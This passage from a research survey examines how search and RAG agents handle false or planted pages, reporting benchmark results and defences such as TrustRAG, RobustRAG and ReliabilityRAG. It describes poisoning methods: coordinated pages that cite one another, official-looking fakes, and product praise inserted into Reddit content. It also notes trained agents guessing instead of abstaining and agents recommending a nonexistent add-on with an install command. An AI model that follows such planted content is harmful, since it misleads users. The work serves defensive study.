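μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If two attempts earn 1 and three earn 0, μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.49, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.22 and each failed one −0.82. Training then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including any careless steps.

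The reward does not depend on which sources the agent used. An attempt that copies the right year from an anonymous page gets the same reward as one that finds it in two official records. "I don't know" normally shares no words with the reference answer, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, and the agent never loses anything by guessing. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the agent searched Wikipedia, where trusting every page usually works.

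Such agents might therefore handle false passages badly. The search-trained models in RAG-Stress had the highest misleading rates, although that test disabled live search.

### Searching raw files by keyword

Many search agents send their queries to a retriever that compares vectors. GrepSeek instead searches the raw text with command-line tools such as grep, which finds the lines that contain a given string, so the collection needs no vectors. The agent can combine conditions, such as finding lines with both "Ostrel" and "opened", and then read the text around a match.

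Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach this skill. Untrained agents wrote commands so broad that the results overwhelmed machines with up to 1,024 GB of memory. Salemi and colleagues therefore began training with 10,000 worked examples. A model that knew the answer worked backwards from it to build a chain of searches, without using the answer as a search term. The reasoning was drafted in forward order by a model that didn't know the answer. GrepSeek's average score over eight question sets was 0.52 with both stages of training, 0.38 without reinforcement learning and 0.32 without the examples.

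Keyword agents were already fairly competitive with vector-based RAG when running on an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2025) report in *Keyword search is all you need* that such an agent averaged 91% of vector-based RAG's answer correctness across five sets of documents. On a set of questions about company filings, it outscored vector search, with 30–33% (the paper's text and table differ) against 24%.

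Newer models have moved the comparison further towards keywords. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, and *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) both used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, used 116 questions about long chat histories. These are the scores in percent, mostly accuracy, except that Salemi and colleagues mainly report F1:

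| Study | Model and software | Vector search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| *A New Role for Relevance* | GPT-5.4 mini | 55 | 78 |
| Salemi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, trained to search | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Sen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 |
| Sen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 |
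| Sen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 |
| Sen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex, results saved to a file | 67.2 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the keyword agent gained more from making better use of documents, by checking exact phrases and following up details, than from finding more of them. They looked at 176 questions that the keyword agent got right and the vector agent got wrong. The vector agent had found at least one of the necessary documents for 142 of these questions, and all the necessary documents for 59. The keyword agent also ran in different software, Claude Code, which may explain some of the gains.

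In Sen and colleagues' experiments, scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 with keyword search scored 93.1% in Chronos, the researchers' own program, and 76.7% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 38 points lower when its keyword results went to a file it had to open than when they went straight into the prompt. But Chronos also gave every agent 15 passages from a vector search before the agent started, so its "keyword" agents weren't using keyword search alone. And in a second experiment, nominally the same combination of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code and keyword search scored 94.0%, a difference that Sen and colleagues don't explain. The size of the software's effect is therefore quite uncertain.

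Keyword search fails when the agent can't guess the wording. GrepSeek did worse than Search-R1 on PopQA, for example, partly because accents in names prevented exact matches. Keyword search also scales poorly. When Li and colleagues enlarged their collection from 100,000 to 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and the agent made 122 tool calls per question instead of 39.

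Combining keyword and vector search helps with large collections. The agent in *A New Role for Relevance* uses vectors to choose which files to search by keyword first and to pick the most promising matches. It scored 84% with 24 tool calls per question, while keyword search alone scored 78% with 99 calls. With a million documents, the combined approach still scored 79%.

None of these comparisons included planted documents. Keyword search removes one weakness, because an attacker gains nothing by tuning a page to an encoder the system doesn't use. But page B contains the words "Ostrel Bridge" and "opened", as A and C do, so the same search would return all three. The attacker only has to include the words an agent is likely to search for.

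### Does searching more help or hurt?

An agent that has read page B can run another search and find A and C. On this view, searching more makes an agent harder to mislead, because it can compare a false claim with other sources.

Models that run their own searches might instead be easier to mislead, because each search is another chance to retrieve a bad page. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,933 top-ranked search results for typical user questions and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similarly poor sites. If bad results were independent, an agent that read five results would have a 20% chance of reading at least one bad one (1 − 0.957⁵), and an agent that read fifty would have an 89% chance. An early false fact can also steer later searches, as when a wrong date leads the agent to look up the mayor of 1937.

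Both effects could occur at once. Which is stronger should depend on how many bad pages the later searches return and whether those pages agree. Random errors rarely agree, so an agent that compares enough sources could discount them. But pages by a single attacker can all give the same wrong year, and the agent may then mistake the results of a further search for confirmation.

### Varying one property of the pages at a time

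Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine with a simulator. For every search, a language model wrote one page of about 100 words to order. The experimenters could set three properties of the pages separately:

- Trustworthiness is whether the page looks credible, judging by its address and style. Its claims may be true either way.
- Relevance is whether the page is about what the agent searched for.
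- Factuality is whether its claims are true.

The experiment had seven scenarios. In one, all three properties applied to 100% of pages. In each of the other six, one property applied to 0% or 50% of pages and the other two stayed at 100%. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus in each scenario, for a total of 33,600 runs. An agent could search up to 100 times per question.

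Search-R1 answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly regardless of how trustworthy the pages looked, even when all its information came from pages in the style of sensational junk sites. It almost always gave an answer, whatever it had found, and when every page was irrelevant, its rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

The GPT-5 systems declined to answer more often. With untrustworthy-looking pages, GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort declined to answer 22.5% of questions, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it tended to keep searching, and the share of runs that used all 100 searches rose from 32.0% to 62.7%. Irrelevant pages had a similar but stronger effect.

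False pages on the right topic were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent trained to search scientific papers, abstained on 38.0% of questions when every page was irrelevant but only 15.2% when every page was false. DR-Tulu, an agent trained to write long answers with citations, answered wrongly 33.8% of the time with irrelevant pages and 59.1% of the time with false ones.

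Rousseau and colleagues suggest that training with narrow rewards makes agents brittle. The pattern is consistent with the reward described above, which gives no credit for abstaining. But the GPT-5 models also differ from the trained agents in size and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

In the trustworthiness condition, the junk-looking pages were accurate, so ignoring their appearance was the right choice for accuracy. Because the experiment never combined a dubious appearance with a false claim, it doesn't show how often Search-R1 would accept page B from a site that looked like a hoax.

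### Giving credit for caution

Plain accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer. Rousseau and colleagues propose a reliability-aware score (RAS) that depends on how good the evidence was. If T, R and F are the shares of pages that were trustworthy, relevant and factual, the reliability of the evidence is:

ρ = T × R × F

A correct answer scores 1, abstaining or running out of searches scores 1 − ρ, and a wrong or malformed answer scores 0. If half the pages are false and all are otherwise good, ρ is 0.5 and abstaining scores 0.5.

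The table shows the scores when one property was at 0%, averaged over the three properties, and when all the pages were good:

| System | Correct, bad pages | RAS, bad pages | Correct, good pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SpiqaDR | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Search-R1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
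| Average of all twelve | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The score separates Search-R1 from GPT-5-mini, which accuracy alone would not do. It can also reward an agent for being reluctant to answer. A system that always abstained would score 1 with bad pages, more than any of the twelve systems, and 0 with good pages, so results from the two conditions should be read together. GPT-5-mini at high effort had the best score with bad pages but answered fewer questions correctly with good pages than Search-R1 did. The formula also gives full credit for abstaining when every page was accurate but looked unreliable, which may not serve a user who wanted the answer.

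These results offer some evidence that further searches help. When half the pages were bad, average accuracy was 57%, much closer to the 66% for good pages than to the 30% for bad ones. The accurate but dubious-looking pages explain part of that. The false pages also disagreed with each other, while the true ones all drew on the same evidence, so an agent that searched several times could find the consistent answer.

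The main limitation of *DeepStress* is that each search returned a single synthetic page. A real search engine returns several pages at once, which an agent can compare, but an agent in *DeepStress* had to search again to find any disagreement. The false pages were also often crude. One described Debussy as a seventeenth-century composer who invented the rules of the fugue, which many models would recognize as false. When every page was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, evidently from parametric knowledge. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, where that knowledge helps little, fell almost to zero.

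### One bad page among real search results

SafeSearch, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, adds one bad page to the end of the real search results. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden advertising, biased content, harmful advice, misinformation and embedded instructions. The user's question is always harmless. The attack succeeds if the final answer shows the harm the page was meant to cause.

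Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in three designs. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90.5% when the system ran one search with the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could choose to run up to three searches, and 57.4% in a deep-research design that split the question up and reviewed its own findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 4.6% when it could choose its searches. They kept only the cases in which the bad page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so these rates are not estimates of everyday risk.

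A further experiment with GPT-4.1-mini bears directly on whether searching more helps. Dong and colleagues gave the agent a budget of three, six or nine searches and either let it decide when to stop or forced it to use them all. The ASR in percent was:

| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, free to stop | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Simple agent, forced to continue | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
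| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, forced to continue | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Requiring the simple agent to run nine searches halved the attack's success rate, but allowing it up to nine had no effect. When the agent could decide when to stop, it tended to settle on an answer too early, presumably because the misleading page seemed to provide one.

The test favours the optimistic expectation that extra searches make a model harder to mislead, though, because the bad page appeared only in the first search. Later searches returned only authentic results, so each one reduced the bad page's share of the results and could not add another bad page.

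Misinformation was the most successful of the five risks overall, and embedded instructions were relatively unsuccessful. When GPT-5 could choose its own searches, it followed none of the embedded instructions but remained vulnerable to other kinds of bad pages. Similarly, in RAG Security Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more robust than other models only against embedded instructions.

A reminder in the prompt that websites may be unreliable made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results beforehand roughly halved the ASR, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages (the next section covers filtering). The same model could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it used them when answering a question. The answers also gave readers little warning, since a model rated their apparent helpfulness at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without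 it.

### Several pages that agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested search agents against an attacker who controls more than one page. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as a request for a product recommendation. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer endorsed the attacker's product or service. The first search always returned at least one planted page, so the results measure how agents respond to such pages, not how hard it is to get the pages into a search engine.

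Of the six kinds of attack, three relied on text hidden from human readers or on misleading search summaries. These rarely worked, with average success rates of 0.3% to 2.4%. The others imitated the signs that people use to judge a source: a page that appears to come from an institution, three pages that independently recommend the same thing, and three pages that cite one another. The success rates in percent for six of the thirteen models were:

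| Model | All attacks | One official-looking page | Three agreeing pages | Three pages citing one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
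| Average of all thirteen | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The newest of these models date from spring 2026, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

Agreement between apparently different sources made the attacks much more effective. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results made little difference. Comparing sources is sensible, but these attacks exploit it. For example, if someone planted pages that looked like a newspaper, a museum and a local forum, all wrongly dating the Ostrel Bridge to 1937, cross-checking would favour that year.

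The number of searches didn't explain which models resisted the attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3, but the attacks succeeded more often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches and seems to have relied on what it already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. These results don't contradict the forced-search experiment, which compared the same model with itself and had no second misleading page for it to find.

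Counting endorsements misses some of the planted pages' influence. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's aim. The model rated the shift at 0.3 or more in 15% of the failed attacks in which the planted pages cited one another.

The two most resistant models behaved very differently in a further test, where users asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and three planted pages recommended an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had done well with ordinary products, but on this less familiar subject it recommended the fake add-on in all ten cases and supplied the installation command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but its resistance also made its answers less useful. With no planted pages, it still rejected OpenClaw or a genuine route to an add-on in eight of ten cases.

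A longer prompt that told the agent to compare sources and watch for signs of manipulation helped more than the reminder in SafeSearch had. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The surrounding software also affected the results. Running the models inside OpenClaw made official-looking pages less effective against two of them, but raised the pages' success rate against Gemini 3 Flash by 31.8 points.

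### The same pages in search after search

Deep-research agents may run dozens of searches for one report, which ought to give them a wide range of sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often lead back to the same few pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads, made up between 17% and 23% of the results. For a page u and a topic with n questions, they define recurrence as:

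recurrence(u) = (number of questions for which the agent retrieves u) / n

STORM retrieved one such page for 16 different questions on the same topic, and OmniThink retrieved one video for 11. Someone who comments on a page like that can reach many users without knowing what any of them will ask.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words in praise of an invented product or business to the summary of a single page, without changing anything on the live web. Success again depends on two factors:

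P(report mentions the product) = P(page returned) × P(mention | page returned)

Across the three systems, the altered page came up in 57–76% of runs, and when it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. For Co-STORM, these rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so about 31% of all its reports mentioned the name. When the systems read whole Reddit threads, in which the added text was at most 4% of the total, the name appeared in 30–53% of reports from runs where the altered page came up.

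These results support the pessimistic expectation. STORM retrieved the most pages per question, 28 compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink, and encountered the altered page most often. Once the page had appeared, STORM was little or no more resistant to it than Co-STORM, despite retrieving more than twice as many pages. But Zhang and colleagues tested only three systems and chose the target page for each one separately. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Chen and colleagues found differences between models, so a newer one might do much better, or it might not.

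The subject also made a large difference. When the system had received the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in at least two-thirds of the reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack the commercial systems without altering real pages, but they did count how often the systems cited publicly editable pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The low figure doesn't prove that OpenAI's system is safe, because a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

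After an early version of the paper appeared, a Reddit community about medical supplements realised it was a target of such posts and changed its moderation. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in similar communities. When they altered one page per question, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in about 10% of reports. Leaving out all publicly editable pages would stop the attack, but it made the reports worse because those pages contain the most useful advice for many everyday questions.

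## What can be done when some retrieved passages may be false?

Most defences against false passages leave the collection unchanged and decide, for each question, how far to trust the passages the retriever returns. Rerankers and METEORA's verifier do this in part, with the limits described earlier. The methods below go further, and each relies on a different sign that a passage may be false.

### Passages that look abnormal

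Planted documents for the same question tend to resemble each other, because one attacker wrote them for the same purpose. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors of the retrieved passages into two groups, and treats an unusually dense group as suspect. If the attacker planted only one document, a dense group may contain only genuine passages, so the system also checks how much wording the passages in a group share before deleting any. A later stage combines the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge.

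Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, apply up to three filters to 50 retrieved passages:

1. Clustering: turn the passages into vectors with a different encoder from the retriever's, sort them into three clusters and keep the largest.
2. Wording: discard any passage whose opening nearly repeats the question, as PoisonedRAG's documents do.
3. Consistency: have a language model answer the question without documents, and discard passages that strongly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays. By default, this filter runs only when the other two disagree.

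Bin Munir and colleagues tested both systems against black-box PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents per question and 100 questions per dataset. TrustRAG ran without its check against the model's knowledge. Attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy, in percent, were:

| System | Natural Questions, ASR | Accuracy | HotpotQA, ASR | Accuracy | MS MARCO, ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
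| No attack, no defence | – | 76 | – | 74 | – | 82 |
| Attack, no defence | 67 | 33 | 87 | 13 | 64 | 32 |
| Attack, TrustRAG | 2 | 74 | 11 | 57 | 20 | 60 |
| Attack, TRIS | 3 | 74 | 14 | 58 | 4 | 76 |

The wording filter accounts for most of TRIS's success, and by itself reduced the ASR on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But it is easy to evade. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, nearly all the planted documents still reached the top 50, and the ASR against clustering and the wording filter together rose from 3% to 32%. Running the consistency filter on every passage lowered the ASR to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues haven't yet tested an attacker who also knows which encoder the clustering uses.

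In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack that avoids both signs because its documents neither repeat the question nor cluster tightly. They planted ten documents per HotpotQA question and used Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. Against a filter for repeated questions, PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate of 7.6%, while the new attack reached 75.2%. Against TrustRAG, the rates were 8.2% and 29.1%. TrustRAG still blocked much of the new attack, but the model's accuracy with it was 33.8%, below the 37.2% it scored with no documents.

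Filtering can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On HotpotQA with no planted documents, TrustRAG removed 13% of the passages, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. Jung and colleagues also used NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model can know from training. There TrustRAG removed 91% of the passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Changing its density threshold raised that to 12.6% at best. So few passages may have survived because genuine reports of the same event also resemble each other, and the model has no knowledge of its own that could support them.

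The bridge example has the same problem. The vectors of A, B and C lie close together, so a clustering filter would probably keep all three or drop all three. B doesn't copy the question, so the wording filter would keep it. The consistency filter would abstain, because the model can't produce the year on its own.

### Passages that dominate the answer

A filter can also run after the generator has produced an answer, and look for the passage that influenced it most. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, reason that if a few planted passages override a larger number of honest ones, they must have an unusually strong effect on the model. They estimate that effect from the model's attention weights, which CrAM adjusts directly. If S_t is the total attention from the answer to the most attended tokens in passage t, the passage's share is:

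share of t = S_t / (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_k)

Suppose the generator answers 1937, and B has a share of 0.6 while A and C have 0.2 each. The filter would remove B as an outlier.

This raised accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences in tests on four datasets and five models. Choudhary and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks that hide the uneven attention, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time.

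The method needs at least two genuine passages that support the correct answer. In the example, if A were the only passage with a date, it too would attract most of the attention, and the filter could remove the one passage that answers the question. The operator also needs access to the attention weights, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide, so Choudhary and colleagues measure attention in a separate open model.

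### Passages that conflict with what the model knows

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) measured how often real search results disagree with a model's parametric knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,000 questions with and without ten passages per question from Google Search. The two answers conflicted on 19.2% of questions. In those cases, the model's own answer was right 47.4% of the time and the answer from the passages was right 52.6% of the time, so always favouring one side would be little better than choosing between them at random.

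Their method, Astute RAG, compares the two sides through a series of prompts:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question as a passage of its own, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. It sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups that agree with each other, keeps track of where each came from, and drops irrelevant text.
3. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses one, considering the sources, the number of passages that agree and how thorough they are.

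When every retrieved passage was unhelpful, Astute RAG was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the same model without retrieval.

In later tests, Astute RAG scored lower than ordinary RAG on clean data and was vulnerable to attack when run with a small model. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Natural Questions with ten passages. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, Astute RAG scored 59.0%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG. When the top passage contained embedded instructions, Astute RAG still scored 58.0%, while ordinary RAG fell to 31.2%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, the same attack reduced Astute RAG's score from 62.2% to 9.0%, below the 37.4% for ordinary RAG. The prompt used for the comparison in step 2 contains the planted text, so the embedded instructions may have disrupted the defence. An attacker who tailored the instructions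 to Astute RAG's prompts could presumably do more damage.

Astute RAG also does not help much with facts the model never learned. For the Ostrel Bridge, step 1 should produce nothing, and the model would have to choose between 1931 and 1937 using only the retrieved passages.

### Answering from each passage separately

RAG systems usually put all the retrieved passages in one prompt, so a planted passage can discredit the others. CorruptRAG does this by calling the correct answer outdated. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the generator answer from each passage in a separate prompt and then combining the answers. A planted passage can then spoil only the answer generated from it.

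This limit makes certified robustness possible, which is a proof that no change to a stated number of passages can alter the result beyond a stated bound. In a simplified version with ten passages, the answer in each passage counts as one vote. Six passages support one answer, two support another, and two contain no answer, so they add no votes.

An attacker who replaces one passage does the most damage by turning a supporter of the leading answer into a supporter of its rival. That leaves 5 votes to 3, so the leader still wins. Replacing two passages can leave 4 to 4, and the result is no longer certain. The answer is therefore certified against one replacement. In general, with v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against r replacements if:

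v₁ − r > v₂ + r, or equivalently v₁ − v₂ > 2r

The proof holds whatever the attacker writes and however much the attacker knows about the system. But it shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, since all six supporting passages could repeat the same misprint.

For the bridge, A and C outvote B by 2 to 1, and D to H abstain. A one-vote lead is too small to certify the answer against even one replaced passage. Suppose the attacker plants a second page, B2, which also gives 1937 and has the same similarity score as B. With k = 3, the system retrieves A, B and B2, and the wrong year wins by 2 to 1. If the system reads every passage, the vote is tied at 2 to 2.

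Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who inserts passages rather than replacing chosen ones. Inserting r passages pushes out the r lowest-ranked ones, so an answer is certified if it leads by more than r votes among the passages that remain. If the two abstaining passages in the ten-passage example rank last, two insertions push out only those, and the answer still leads 6 to 2 among the remaining passages. It is therefore certified against two insertions.

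### How RobustRAG combines free-text answers

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG has two other rules.

The keyword rule extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold:

μ = min(α × n, β)

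Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and α and β are settings. The generator then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone.

Unlike a vote, the keyword rule can keep more than one answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. In the ten-passage example, n is 8 and the threshold is 1.6, so the answer with six votes and the answer with two both survive. The generator must then choose between them from an alphabetical list without counts, so the simple certificate doesn't carry over. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues instead work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, run the generator on each set and record the worst result.

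The token rule combines the passages while the generator is writing. At each step, it adds the probabilities that the separate prompts give to each next token and picks the token with the highest total. One inserted passage can change the difference between two totals by at most 1, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. For long answers, if the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token that the model would write without any documents.

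Xiang and colleagues tested these rules on 100 questions per dataset, with ten passages and one inserted by the attacker. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B, in percent, was:

| Questions | Rule | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keyword | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Token | 61 | 61 | 31 |
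| Natural Questions | Keyword | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Token | 57 | 53 | 36 |

A certified accuracy of 34% means that for 34 of the 100 questions, no inserted passage could have made the answer wrong. Actual attacks did less damage than this worst case. When one passage contained embedded instructions, the keyword rule still answered 64% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, and the attack success rate was 12%, compared with 97% for ordinary RAG.

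RobustRAG usually performed only slightly worse than ordinary RAG on clean data. The largest loss on short answers was seven points, for Mistral-7B with the token rule, and it disappeared when the generator answered from groups of three passages. Larger groups weaken the guarantee, though, because ten passages in groups of three give only four answers, and one planted passage can spoil a quarter of them. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the rule and the length of the prompts.

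RobustRAG's guarantee covers any adaptive attack, but only up to the stated number of corrupted passages. Certified accuracy was zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages. When Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question, enough to fill at least half of the retrieved set, their attack succeeded against RobustRAG on 61.3% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Contradictions and reliable sources

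A vote gives a page on the tenth rank of a search engine the same weight as the page on the first. Shen and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since search companies have spent decades making the top positions hard to manipulate. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, uses the rank as a sign of reliability. (The similarly named ReliableRAG instead gives each triple a credibility score.) It works in four steps:

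1. The generator answers from each document separately, and the system drops documents that produce "I don't know".
2. A language-inference model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system draws a graph with a line between any two documents whose answers conflict.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
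4. The generator reads the selected documents together and writes the final answer.

In the bridge example, B conflicts with A and C, so the largest consistent set is A and C. After the attacker adds B2, a system that reads four passages finds two equally large sets, A with C and B with B2. It chooses the first because A has the highest rank. If B had scored 0.87 instead of 0.84, the same rule would have chosen the false pair. With k = 3, the system doesn't read C, so the false pair is the largest consistent set.

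The results below are for the four systems with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. The planted passage contained embedded instructions and was ranked either first or tenth. Natural Questions results are percent accuracy, and biography results are a model's ratings out of 100.

| System | Natural Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted tenth | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted tenth |
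|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Astute RAG | 59.0 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
| RobustRAG, keyword rule | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing on clean data and had the best results under attack. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements without instructions. But neither kind of planted text was written to fool the language-inference model, so the experiment doesn't test ReliabilityRAG against an adaptive attacker.

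Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is more conditional than RobustRAG's. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the probability that the selected set contains none of them approaches 1 as the number of documents grows. The language-inference model must also make few enough mistakes. With m honest documents, two conditions apply:

- The probability of a false alarm between two honest answers must be below μ/m.
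- The probability of missing a conflict between an honest and a planted answer must be below roughly ((1 − μ)m − 1) / (2.72m).

Raising the constant μ, which must be under 0.5, loosens one limit and tightens the other. With eight honest documents and μ = 0.4, the limits are 5% for false alarms and about 17% for missed conflicts. With 40 honest documents, false alarms must stay below 1%. More documents therefore strengthen the guarantee only if the model also becomes more accurate. The language-inference model that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on one with deliberately difficult examples. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the limits, but they suggest that an attacker who chose the wording carefully could push the model's error rates above the limits.

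Checking every possible set is fast for 20 documents but impractical for much longer lists. For 50 documents, ReliabilityRAG instead draws 20 random samples of two documents each, generates an answer from each sample, and applies the contradiction graph to those answers. By default, each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy on Natural Questions even when the attacker controlled 40% of the documents, while RobustRAG's accuracy collapsed when the attacker controlled a much smaller share.

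That result depends heavily on where the planted documents were. The attacker controlled the lowest-ranked documents, and under the default weights, ranks 31 to 50 account for only 3.7% of the draws. Planting a single document at rank 1, which accounts for 10% of the draws, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.8%. The weighting makes sense for a web search engine that is hard to manipulate. But in a system that ranks passages only by vector similarity, planted documents often rank first, so the same weighting would favour the attacker.

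### Answers that need several passages

Answering from each passage separately suits a question such as when the bridge opened, because one passage can contain the complete answer. It fails on the question of who was mayor when the bridge opened, which needs two passages. A model that reads passage A and a list of mayors separately should answer "I don't know" for each. RobustRAG would have no answers to combine, and ReliabilityRAG would discard both passages before looking for contradictions.

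Xiang and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work, but suggest splitting them into single-fact questions and running RobustRAG on each one. That could work here, although a wrong answer for the year would still lead to the wrong mayor.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested RobustRAG under attack on HotpotQA and got inconsistent results. It answered 5% correctly in their main test of 100 questions. In a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 53% correctly with the same setting and 67% with a better one. They couldn't explain the difference, and they used a simplified method of extracting keywords.

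Long answers cause a different problem because they may need facts that appear in only one passage. In a biography, for example, one passage may cover the subject's education and another an award. For biographies, RobustRAG's keyword rule sets α to 0.4 and β to 4, so if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in four of them to be kept. This filters out planted text but also any true detail that only one passage reports, which is consistent with the keyword rule's low biography scores in the table above. The token rule kept more detail. With Llama-2-7B and no attack, one version scored 70.6 on biographies, compared with 62.2 for the keyword rule and 71.8 for ordinary RAG. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of the loss because its generator reads the selected documents in full.

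### Checking long answers claim by claim

Selecting whole documents is still a crude method when a document contains one false sentence among twenty true ones. *MIRAGE*, which Eletter, Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026, checks individual sentences instead. (It has no connection with the single-document attack of the same name.) The method has four main steps:

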